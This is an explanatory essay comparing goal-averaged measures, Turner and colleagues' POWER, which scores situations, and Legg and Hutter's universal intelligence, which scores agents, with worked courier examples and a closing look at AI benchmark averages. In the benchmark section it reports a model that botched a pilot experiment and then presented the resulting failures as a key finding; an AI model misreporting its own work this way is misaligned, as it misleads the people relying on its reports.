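# Averaging over goals: scoring what a situation offers and scoring what an agent achieves

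## Why measures of power average over goals

A goal-averaged measure is a formal score of power or ability that covers many possible goals. To compute one, a researcher picks a range of goals, works out how well each would be achieved, and takes a weighted average. Most such measures come from research on artificial intelligence, where they give precise meaning to claims that a system is capable or would seek power. Political scientists had earlier averaged over people's preferences to measure the power of voters.

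Two of the best-known definitions in this area are worded similarly but apply to different things. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". This power depends on the state an agent is in, so someone under physical restraint has little of it, however clever she is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Here the agent itself is scored on how well it does across many environments, good and bad.

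### A courier with a parcel

The difference can be stated exactly in the vocabulary of decision processes, which both papers use in slightly different forms. For example, a bicycle courier has to bring a parcel to the address on its label. The town has three addresses: a bakery, a clinic and a school. Some couriers start at the market square, where one street leads to the bakery and another to a bridge. From the bridge, one street leads to the clinic and another to the school. Other couriers start at the harbour yard, where the only street out leads to the bakery. Couriers hand over the parcel at the first address they reach, even if it is the wrong one, and the job ends.

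The courier's *state* is her location. Taking a street is an *action*, and the street map determines her next state. In general, the rules may give only probabilities for the next state, since a street may be blocked one day in ten. A state and these rules together make up a *situation*. The courier's *policy* is her rule for choosing streets based on her location and the label. A *reward function* represents her goal by assigning a number to each state. For a clinic parcel, it assigns 1 to being at the clinic and 0 to being anywhere else.

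Later rewards usually count for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a delivery two streets away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The choice of γ can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has a total of 36 and the other agent has about 90, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to depend on such a parameter, and they eventually avoided it by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

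The *value* of a policy, written V(policy, situation, goal), is the expected total reward from following it, discounted where a discount applies. *Optimal value* is the highest V that any policy reaches for a given situation and goal.

Two couriers now take the job. Ida reads the label and takes the shortest route. Ben always rides to the bakery without looking at the label.

| Courier and starting point | Bakery parcel | Clinic parcel | School parcel | Average |
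|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, market square | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Ida, harbour yard | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ben, market square | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ben, harbour yard | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last column averages over the goal, weighting each address equally. This removes one of the three arguments of V and leaves the policy and the situation. We can then remove either one.

Maximising over the policy leaves a score for the situation:

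situation score = average over goals of [ the maximum over policies of V(policy, situation, goal) ]

Nobody can do better than Ida in this town, so her rows are also the optimal values. The square scores 0.84 and the yard 0.3, whoever is standing there. We take the maximum for each goal before averaging, so each goal is scored under the policy that suits it best. To get their measure, POWER, Turner and colleagues rescale this average and remove the reward for the present state.

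Averaging over situations as well as goals leaves a score for the agent:

agent score = average over goals and situations of V(policy, situation, goal)

With equal weight on the two starting points, Ida scores 0.57 and Ben 0.3. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's proposed measure, is also a weighted sum, taken over all computable environments with more weight on simpler ones.

Ida in the yard and Ben in the square both average 0.3, but for different reasons. Moving Ida to the square raises her average by 0.54. Moving Ben from the yard to the square doesn't raise his, because he never takes the extra streets. A score for the situation misses Ben's failure to use those streets, and a score for the agent counts the yard's limits against everyone who might start there.

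Turner and colleagues keep the goal separate from the environment, while Legg and Hutter make it part of the environment. Turner and colleagues first describe states, actions and transitions without rewards, then consider many reward functions for that same structure. In Legg and Hutter's "Two Coins Game", a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The environment includes both the coin tosses and the payment rule. If the rule changed so that wrong guesses won, the coins would behave as before, but the player would face a new environment by their definition. Their average over environments is therefore an average over situations and goals together.

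They add a signal that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and leave the agent to discover what brings the signal about, much as a trainer rewards an animal with food. They use a signal because an agent with a built-in goal can pursue only that goal, and explaining a goal in words assumes more grasp of language than a dog or many machines have. In the courier's case, the label identifies the goal. Without a signal or a label, a single policy could hardly do well at many goals, because it could not tell them apart.

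### Getting what one wants by luck

Ben and Ida both score 0.9 at the market square with a parcel for the bakery. Ben succeeds every time the parcel is for the bakery, so watching him deliver only those for a week would reveal no problem. To find out what he can do, someone has to give him a parcel for a different destination.

Political theorists faced the same problem with social power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out and criticises two attempts to solve it. The first is by the political philosopher Brian Barry, who defines luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. In his account, an actor has more power the wider the range of other people's unfavourable preferences against which he would still be decisive. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more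 often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who works with rational choice theory, turned this into a definition in which an actor's power is the probability that he gets what he wants if he acts, taken across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in everyone else's preferences. Power is a disposition, so unlike luck, it doesn't vary with what others happen to want. Dowding added that some groups are "systematically lucky". Capitalists, for instance, often get the policies they like without doing anything, because elected governments with short time horizons have their own reasons to avoid hurting business.

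Lukes and Haglund find the idea of systematic luck close to a contradiction. They argue that luck means chance or fate, and that neither explains why the same people keep getting their way. In their view, capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their business, and this is power even if nobody intends it or intervenes. Dowding's *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* has since defended systematic luck and the use of measurement in analysing concepts. The disagreement is about where luck ends and power begins. It does not affect the point that matters for a formal measure, that a record of satisfied wishes does not by itself establish power.

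Dowding's test holds the actor's own wants fixed and varies the wants of other people. Other people's preferences partly determine what follows from an action, so in V(policy, situation, goal) they belong to the situation. The test therefore varies the situation and not the goal, although it is easy to misread as an average over goals.

Voting theory has long done something similar. Kirsch (2017) explains in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* that the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power gives every coalition of voters equal probability, as if each voter decided independently of the rest. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 per cent of a company, and a motion needs more than half. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways. The largest holder's vote settles the result in three of the four, and each of the others' votes settles it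 in one, so the holder of 49 per cent has no more voting power than the holder of 1 per cent. A single vote may not reveal these differences in power, because all three shareholders might be on the winning side.

The test that varies the agent's own preferences comes from Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*. To find out whether someone has the power to obtain an outcome, we ask whether it would come about if she favoured it. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, and would have done so whatever you wanted, you have merely benefited. The same is true of a lifetime of clean tap water, because the pipes would still have carried water if you had preferred kombucha. Averaging over goals makes this test systematic by changing the goal, keeping the rest of the world the same, and checking whether the result follows.

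Abizadeh also uses the test to argue against Barry and Dowding, because an agent can pass it without acting. On this account, a mafia godfather has power if his henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out, even if he never says a word. The standard formalism is narrower than this concept of power. In the model that Turner and colleagues use, the next state depends on the present state and the action, so the agent's goal can affect the next state only through the action. To represent henchmen who respond to an unspoken wish, the modeller would have to add the wish to the state.

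Another of Abizadeh's cases shows that "replace the goal" can be ambiguous. A small businessman cannot leave town, but his taxes stay low because the government fears that hundreds of others like him would leave. Abizadeh counts this as power, since taxes would rise if small capitalists came to prefer a better-educated workforce. This assumes that they all change their preference together. If only the businessman's preference changed, taxes would stay the same, so a score that varies one agent's goal and holds everyone else fixed would group him with the owner of the splashed garden.

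Turner and colleagues take their concept of power from what philosophers call the dispositional view, citing Faridun Sattarov. On this view, power is an ability to achieve a range of goals, whether or not its holder uses it. Dispositions and abilities can exist without being exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities gives the examples of a glass that is fragile while it stands whole on the shelf and a person who can raise her arm while it hangs at her side. If power is like that, then the goals an agent does not have are as relevant to its power as the goal it has, just as a glass's fragility depends on how it would respond to being struck, even if nothing ever strikes it.

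### Not knowing the goal

A second, more practical reason to average, which can conflict with the first, is that often nobody knows what the agent wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the ordinary concept of power is ambiguous and that, in one natural sense, it means the ability to bring about what you want. But predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goals requires a notion of power that does not depend on them. He therefore defines power as a ranking of situations, which he represents as decision trees (branching diagrams of choices and chance events). To model the ignorance, he imagines drawing the agent's goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences ruled out except complete indifference. Turner and colleagues give similar reasons for treating the reward function as uncertain. A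 developer may know where a system will run without knowing exactly what it will optimise, and someone thinking about future agents knows even less. They add that their results do not depend on such uncertainty.

These two reasons give different meanings to the weights in the average. Suppose the dispatcher announces that every parcel today is for the bakery. Someone predicting how the couriers will fare would then put all the weight on the bakery, which makes the yard as good a place as the square, at 0.9 each. Someone measuring how much power the two places confer would leave the weights unchanged, because a courier in the yard still could not reach the clinic if a parcel were addressed there. Lukes and Haglund suggest a further basis for weights when they observe that one person has more power than another if she can bring about more *significant* outcomes, and that judging significance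 involves values. A goal distribution can thus represent a forecast, a test of ability or a judgment of importance, and an argument that starts with one and ends with another is no longer about the same thing.

### Position, agent, or this agent in this position

Averaging over goals still leaves open what the score measures. Some writers hold that power depends on both the agent and the situation. Pratto (2016), in *On power and empowerment*, traces it to a party's capacity combined with what the surroundings offer. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that measuring a voter's success requires both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. Recent proposals for AI systems that preserve human power also combine the two. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from how well a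 particular person in a particular state can attain each of her possible goals. They then combine these abilities so that someone who can choose between k goals, and be sure of attaining whichever she picks, scores the base-2 logarithm of k. Ida at the square would get about 1.58, and Ben, in the same spot, 0. Heitzig and Potham add up over goals where others average, so putting an unreachable goal on the list does not lower the score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) takes up the same measure and stresses that it does not depend on which goal the person actually holds.

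When someone calls a system "powerful" or "capable", the claim may be about the position, the agent, or this agent in this position. Suppose a bank connects a program to its payment system and a critic calls the program powerful. If the critic means that whoever controlled the connection could do a great deal, the claim is about the position, and it would be true even if the program were too crude to use the connection. If the evidence is high marks across thousands of unrelated tasks, the claim is about the agent, and it would also be true of a copy running on a computer with no connection to anything. Whether this program could move the bank's money depends on both the position and the agent, so it can't be determined from the program's permissions alone or its marks alone.

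## How to score a situation by the best that could be achieved from it

A modeller can score a position without knowing who will occupy it. She needs the rules of the environment, a range of goals and a discount rate. The courier's town can serve as an example with one rule changed. Instead of the job ending at the first delivery, the courier now stays at the address she reaches and, if it is the right one, collects a reward of 1 at every time step from then on. The calculation has five steps.

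1. *Fix the dynamics.* List the states, the actions open to the agent in each, and the probability of each next state. The list contains no rewards yet.
2. *Choose a goal distribution.* Here bakery, clinic and school parcels each get a weight of one third.
3. *Find the optimal value for each goal.* With γ = 0.9, an unending series of 1s that starts now is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The bakery is one street from the market square, so a bakery parcel is worth 9 there. The clinic and the school are two streets away, and their parcels are worth 8.1 each. From the harbour yard the values are 9, 0 and 0.
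4. *Average.* The square gets 8.4 and the yard 3.
5. *Normalise.* Convert these totals into an average reward per step.

Turner and colleagues call the result of step 4 the *average optimal value* of a state s:

average optimal value(s) = average over R of V\*(s, R)

Here R is a reward function drawn from the goal distribution, and V\*(s, R) is the optimal value under R, starting from s. Turner and colleagues allow only distributions with bounded rewards, so that the average always exists.

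This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which no action can change. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The yard's average optimal value is 3 at γ = 0.9 and 33 at γ = 0.99, although the yard offers the same single street in both cases. POWER corrects both defects:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s, R) − R(s) ]

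Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards from the next step onwards. Their discount weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 1/9, which gives the square a score of 0.93 and the yard a score of 0.33. The yard still scores 0.33 at γ = 0.99.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this ceiling if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there. In the courier's town the ceiling is 1, and the square falls short because two of the addresses are two streets away.

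### The best of several random rewards

Instead of three goals, Turner and colleagues cover infinitely many in their worked example by giving each state its own random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If an agent can choose among n states and stay in the one it picks, it can collect the highest of their n rewards at every step. To find its score, we need the expected value of that highest reward.

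We can find the expected value of M, the highest of the n numbers, by drawing one more number in the same way. The chance that a uniform draw falls below a threshold between 0 and 1 equals the threshold, so the chance that the extra draw falls below M equals the expected value of M. All n + 1 draws are equally likely to be the highest, so the extra draw is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1) and falls below M with probability n/(n + 1). The expected maximum is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Later options add little; a tenth raises the score by less than 0.01.

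### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues apply this to three states in a small environment, which we call the dead end, the middle state and the free state. The figures below use γ = 0.9.

| State | What the agent can do from it | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay for ever | 5 | 0.5 |
| Middle state | Stay, or visit a neighbouring state and come straight back | 5.79 | 0.588 |
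| Free state | Stay, or move to a neighbouring state and remain there if it likes | 6.5 | 0.667 |

In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step, averaging 1/2. From the free state, it can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, so its reward averages 2/3 from the next step on. Neither average depends on γ.

The middle state takes more work. Let a be the reward there and b the reward next door. If a is higher, the best policy is to stay and collect a, a, a, a. If b is higher, the best policy is to go back and forth and collect b, a, b, a, because the agent cannot remain next door. In both cases the agent gets the higher of the two rewards on the first, third and fifth steps, which averages 2/3. On the steps in between it gets a, which averages 1/2. Weighting these by the discount rate gives

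POWER(middle state) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is 0.588 at γ = 0.9. The agent has a real choice between two rewards, but it can enjoy the better one only every other step when that reward lies next door.

The comparison also depends on the discount rate γ. As γ falls towards 0, the middle state's POWER rises towards 2/3 and matches that of the free state, because only the next step counts and both states offer two options for it. As γ approaches 1, the middle state's POWER falls towards 7/12, or about 0.583.

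### Larger environments

For bigger environments, a computer can sample goals. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, did this for grids and mazes in which the agent can stay put or move to an adjacent cell. Harris drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution, computed an optimal policy, and averaged the results over many such reward functions.

For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at the maze's junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. The n/(n + 1) rule predicts this order. When γ is close to 0, POWER is the expected best reward among the cells the agent can occupy at the next step. In a dead end, the agent can stay or go back, which gives 2/3. It has three options in a corridor, which gives 3/4, and four at a junction with three exits, which gives 4/5.

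For a far-sighted agent, the number of exits mattered less than the distance to the rest of the maze. Harris compares a junction at least 10 steps from the far corner with one within 7 steps of every cell. The two had about the same POWER at a short horizon, but at a long horizon the highest scores were around the centre of the maze.

Harris stresses that this finding concerns relative scores, and the absolute differences can be tiny. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a central cell's POWER can exceed its neighbour's by at most 0.01. Harris also writes that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon. That is true in these mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. For example, the middle state's POWER falls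 as γ rises.

### Why the result says nothing about any agent

POWER depends on the state, the dynamics, the goal distribution and the discount rate. The discount rate can describe how patient an agent is, but none of the four describes how well the agent acts. The market square therefore still scores 0.93 when the agent standing in it is Ben, who takes every parcel to the bakery.

This follows from choosing the best policy separately for each goal. If an agent in the free state had to choose a policy before learning its rewards, staying, moving and alternating would each earn 1/2 on average, because every state's reward has the same mean. With rewards of this kind, a policy chosen in advance scores 1/2 from any state in any environment. Any excess over 1/2 in the table therefore comes from fitting the policy to the goal. This is also why Ben, who ignores the label, gains nothing from the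 square.

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows its goal and the dynamics completely. If only one sequence of moves in a billion opens a vault, POWER is calculated as if any agent in front of the vault knew that sequence. Turner and colleagues define a separate version for agents that could not find it.

### Which goals count, and for how much

The ranking in the table depends on the goal distribution. If all the weight is on a single goal that gives a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. The middle and free states have 0, because the agent cannot get from either of them to the dead end. Turner and colleagues point out this dependence themselves, and *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats it as the main problem with the definition. Anyone who reports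 a POWER score should therefore report the distribution with it.

For some pairs of states, changing the weights cannot reverse the order. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, counts one state as at least as powerful as another only if its optimal value is at least as high for every goal, which means every weighted average of optimal values is at least as high too. For the three parcels, the square is at least as powerful as the yard by this test, since its optimal values are 9, 8.1 and 8.1 and the yard's are 9, 0 and 0. Under Tarsney's related test, an agent gains power if it can still bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, as well as new ones.

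In many pairs of situations, neither is at least as good as the other for every goal. In Oberman's example, a wealthy person cannot leave the house and a poor person can travel, so each has an advantage the other lacks. A user of POWER can first compare two states goal by goal. If one state is at least as good for every goal, the choice of weights hardly matters. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the weights, and they need their own defence.

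The size of the rewards matters as well as the weights. Take the bridge, which is one street from the clinic and one from the school but has no route to the bakery. With a reward of 1 for each correct delivery, the bridge has a POWER of 0.67 and the yard 0.33. Now let bakery deliveries pay 10, and leave all three weights at one third. The yard rises to 3.33 and the bridge stays where it was. (Any bakery reward above 2 is enough to put the yard ahead.)

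Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the best route, so no courier would ride differently after this change. But two modellers who agree on how likely each goal is, and on what an agent with each goal would do, could still rank the yard and the bridge in opposite orders by scaling the rewards differently. Requiring rewards to be bounded does not prevent this, because the bound could be 10 instead of 1.

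Putting every goal on the same scale keeps goals with very large rewards from dominating the total. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does this by treating a goal as a set of states and scoring it by the discounted probability of reaching that set, which always lies between 0 and 1. Attaining any one goal then counts as much as attaining any other, which a user may not want if some goals are trivial.

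Even on a common scale, the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward raises every state's POWER by 1, so the dead end goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and the free state from 0.67 to 1.67. This preserves the order of the states and the gaps between their scores but changes the ratios, so the table does not show that the free state confers a third more power than the dead end. Oberman objects to POWER partly for this reason. In Oberman's view, a measure of power should track the ability to change outcomes, and POWER also counts how good the reachable outcomes already are. An agent in the dead end can change nothing, yet it scores 1/2. When rewards are independent and uniform, subtracting 1/2 from every score corrects for this.

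A user should also check the list of states from step 1, because when every state gets its own random reward, splitting one state into two creates an extra option. Suppose the modeller splits the free state's neighbour into two states, one with a lamp on and one with it off, and the agent can move to either and stay there. The agent now has three rewards to choose from instead of two, so the free state's POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4. This increase is correct if the goals under consideration could depend on the lamp. If none of them does, the two lamp states should share one reward, which keeps the score at 2/3.

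## How to score an agent by what it actually achieves

POWER scores a situation regardless of which agent is in it. To score a courier instead, we keep the same courier and change the town. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the agent, so that the same policy faces every test.
2. Run it in many environments without telling it which one it is in.
3. Record the reward it obtains in each.
4. Multiply each result by a weight for that environment, and add up.

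Legg and Hutter put these steps into one formula for universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one a computer program could simulate. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) shrinks as the environment gets more complex.

### What an environment includes

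An agent in this framework is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives a probability for each possible next action. How it computes these probabilities doesn't affect its score, so a gigantic table of precomputed answers would score as high as a thinking person who earned the same rewards. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well a machine works.

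The environment takes the same history and returns the next observation and reward, so it includes the goal, as in the Two Coins Game. Legg and Hutter grant that a separate goal system that assigns rewards based on the state of the world would be more accurate, but they make it part of the environment for simplicity. The environment also determines what follows from the agent's first action, so it includes the starting position too.

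In the courier's town, three labels and two starting points make six environments. Ida gets no credit for the market square, since Ben's average includes it too. Similarly, sitting on a throne doesn't raise a king's score, because the sum includes both the throne and the dungeon for every agent.

Legg and Hutter cap total reward at 1 instead of discounting it, which lets each environment have its own timing. One environment may give all its reward at the first step, while another may give none until the millionth. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ plans only about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 20 steps for γ = 0.95. For any fixed γ, some tasks require planning further ahead than that.

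The cap also stops any environment from dominating the sum with large rewards, as the bakery dominated POWER when its deliveries had a reward of 10. But the cap still allows environments whose total reward can never exceed 0.01, and an agent gains almost nothing by mastering one of them.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that reason this way.

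The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing on a chosen computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's counts 1/1,024 as much. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, which keeps Υ between 0 and 1.

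The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is, and a complex environment can be easy. If an environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, any policy is perfect there, however complex the rest of it is.

Weighting environments by simplicity also reduces the effect of luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note, except in the 13th round, when he shoots anyone who says it. A sensible player will have learned to say "Yes" by then and will die, while a less intelligent player may say "No" and survive. The sum includes such environments, but the exception takes extra bits to describe, so they get less weight than the same game without it.

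For an invented example, take three environments with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in simplest (weight 1/2) | Reward in middle (weight 1/4) | Reward in most complex (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

The specialist is perfect in the most complex environment, but that adds only 0.125 to its score, which is less than the generalist gets from the simplest environment alone.

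### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test the formula by checking whether it ranks familiar agents sensibly. A random agent scores low, but above zero, because some environments give reward whatever it does. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, resembles the specialist in the table. It excels at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless without its engineers' help.

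A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. It does poorly in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because its table doesn't record the previous action. A learner whose table covers the last two steps can solve this environment.

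That second learner still fails on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next step gives sixteen times as much as resting would. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Each of these learners can do what its predecessor could and more, so Legg and Hutter expect its Υ to be higher. They find more complicated agents hard to rank. They do not rank humans, but suggest that people might not score so far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

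AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, has the maximum score, as expected, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from the theory of AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

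Even AIXI cannot get the maximum score in every environment. Suppose that in one environment moving left first brings the full reward and moving right first brings nothing forever, and that in another, equally simple environment the rewards are reversed. AIXI has to make its first move before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, so it fails in one of them.

### The choice of reference machine

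The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, called the *reference machine*. Switching to a different machine can change K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Even a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. A much smaller change is enough to reverse the ranking in the invented example. If the first and third environments swap weights, the specialist scores 0.54 and the generalist 0.35.

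Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They propose allowing only simple machines, and expect the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also report that the ranking of their simple learners did not depend much on the choice of machine. But they had found no elegant way to choose the right machine.

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter take an AIXI built on one machine and describe an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently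 scores at least 0.999, however stupid it is. They also prove that for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine that gives it nearly the maximum score.

A bad machine can ruin AIXI's behavior as well as its score. Leike and Hutter construct one that gives heavy weight to an environment where departing from a certain habit brings zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to the habit as long as it yields a modest reward, because trying anything else looks too dangerous. If the habit is a way of predicting digits that gets only every third one right, AIXI does worse than it would by tossing a coin.

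With POWER, a modeller can sometimes rank two situations without settling the weights, because one is at least as good as the other for every goal. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens with agents when the list contains all computable environments. If one agent beats another in some environment, there is a different environment where, once their actions differ, the loser gets reward for ever and the winner gets none. Ida does not beat Ben everywhere, because reading the label lowers the reward in some environments. Every ranking of two agents by Υ therefore depends on the weights.

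Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They report that the physicist Markus Müller tried to define one and proved that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another option is to require a short translator to some reference machine, but people would still have to agree on that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their proofs don't establish how much real agents' scores would vary between sensible machines, and only experiments could show that.

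### Early attempts to compute it

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the first usable test in this family, the C-Test, in 1998, before Υ was introduced. It asks for the next letter in sequences of known complexity, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) or the harder a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). People who took it got plausible scores. But the test-taker never acts on anything, so the C-Test cannot measure how well an agent explores.

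Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, went further and built interactive environments out of random programs. The programs use BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that produces random symbols. When a computer generates programs symbol by symbol at random, short ones come up more often than long ones. A plain average over the sample therefore gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to compute K.

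Legg and Veness also had to depart from the theory in other ways. It is impossible to tell in general whether a program will stop, so they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in one round. It is also impossible to tell in general whether a program stays within the cap on total reward, so they used trials of fixed length with rewards between −100 and +100. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

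In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. A simple agent that tracked average rewards did better than chance, three versions of a standard learning algorithm did better still, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Choosing a trial length therefore means choosing whether to favor quick or patient agents, a choice that the cap on total reward was meant to remove.

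The results hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the language, such as the number of symbols on its tape. However, they tried no other language, and they say the measure's dependence on the reference machine is perhaps its most worrying problem. They note that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists. They add that a more complex machine could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would be weighted by its real-world likelihood, but it would be far harder to build.

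### Finite lists of tasks

People who evaluate AI systems today mostly choose the tasks themselves instead of using random programs. They run a model on a finite list of tasks and report its average score. The average weights the listed tasks, often equally, and gives every other task zero weight.

The research group Epoch AI does this in two ways. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on these tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

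Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an earlier round, that the percentages are shares of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65 per cent each, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, limited output so tightly in a pilot experiment that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with this kind of error can still earn marks on other points.

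Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. With equal weights, each task is worth about nine points of the average, so a few tasks can open a 17-point gap. The list also changes over time. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find out what models can't do yet, but it lowers the averages and makes them a poor record of progress.

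A different list of tasks can produce a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from fields where they think advanced AI will matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. Astra therefore ties with Fable 5.2 on one list, trails it on another and ranks above it on a third, and all three results can be correct.

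The index can hide similar differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits it by subject for two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone who used the overall score to choose between them for writing software would have picked the weaker model for that work.

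Some kinds of work hardly appear on any list. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks that imitate paid digital work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Even very high scores would not imply that a model could do a whole job, which requires first working out what the task is.

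### Whether an average measures a capability

Suppose two couriers each deliver 60 parcels out of 100. The first fails 40 per cent of the time at any distance, while the second always delivers within five streets and always gets lost beyond that. They have the same average, but only the first has any chance of finding an address ten streets away.

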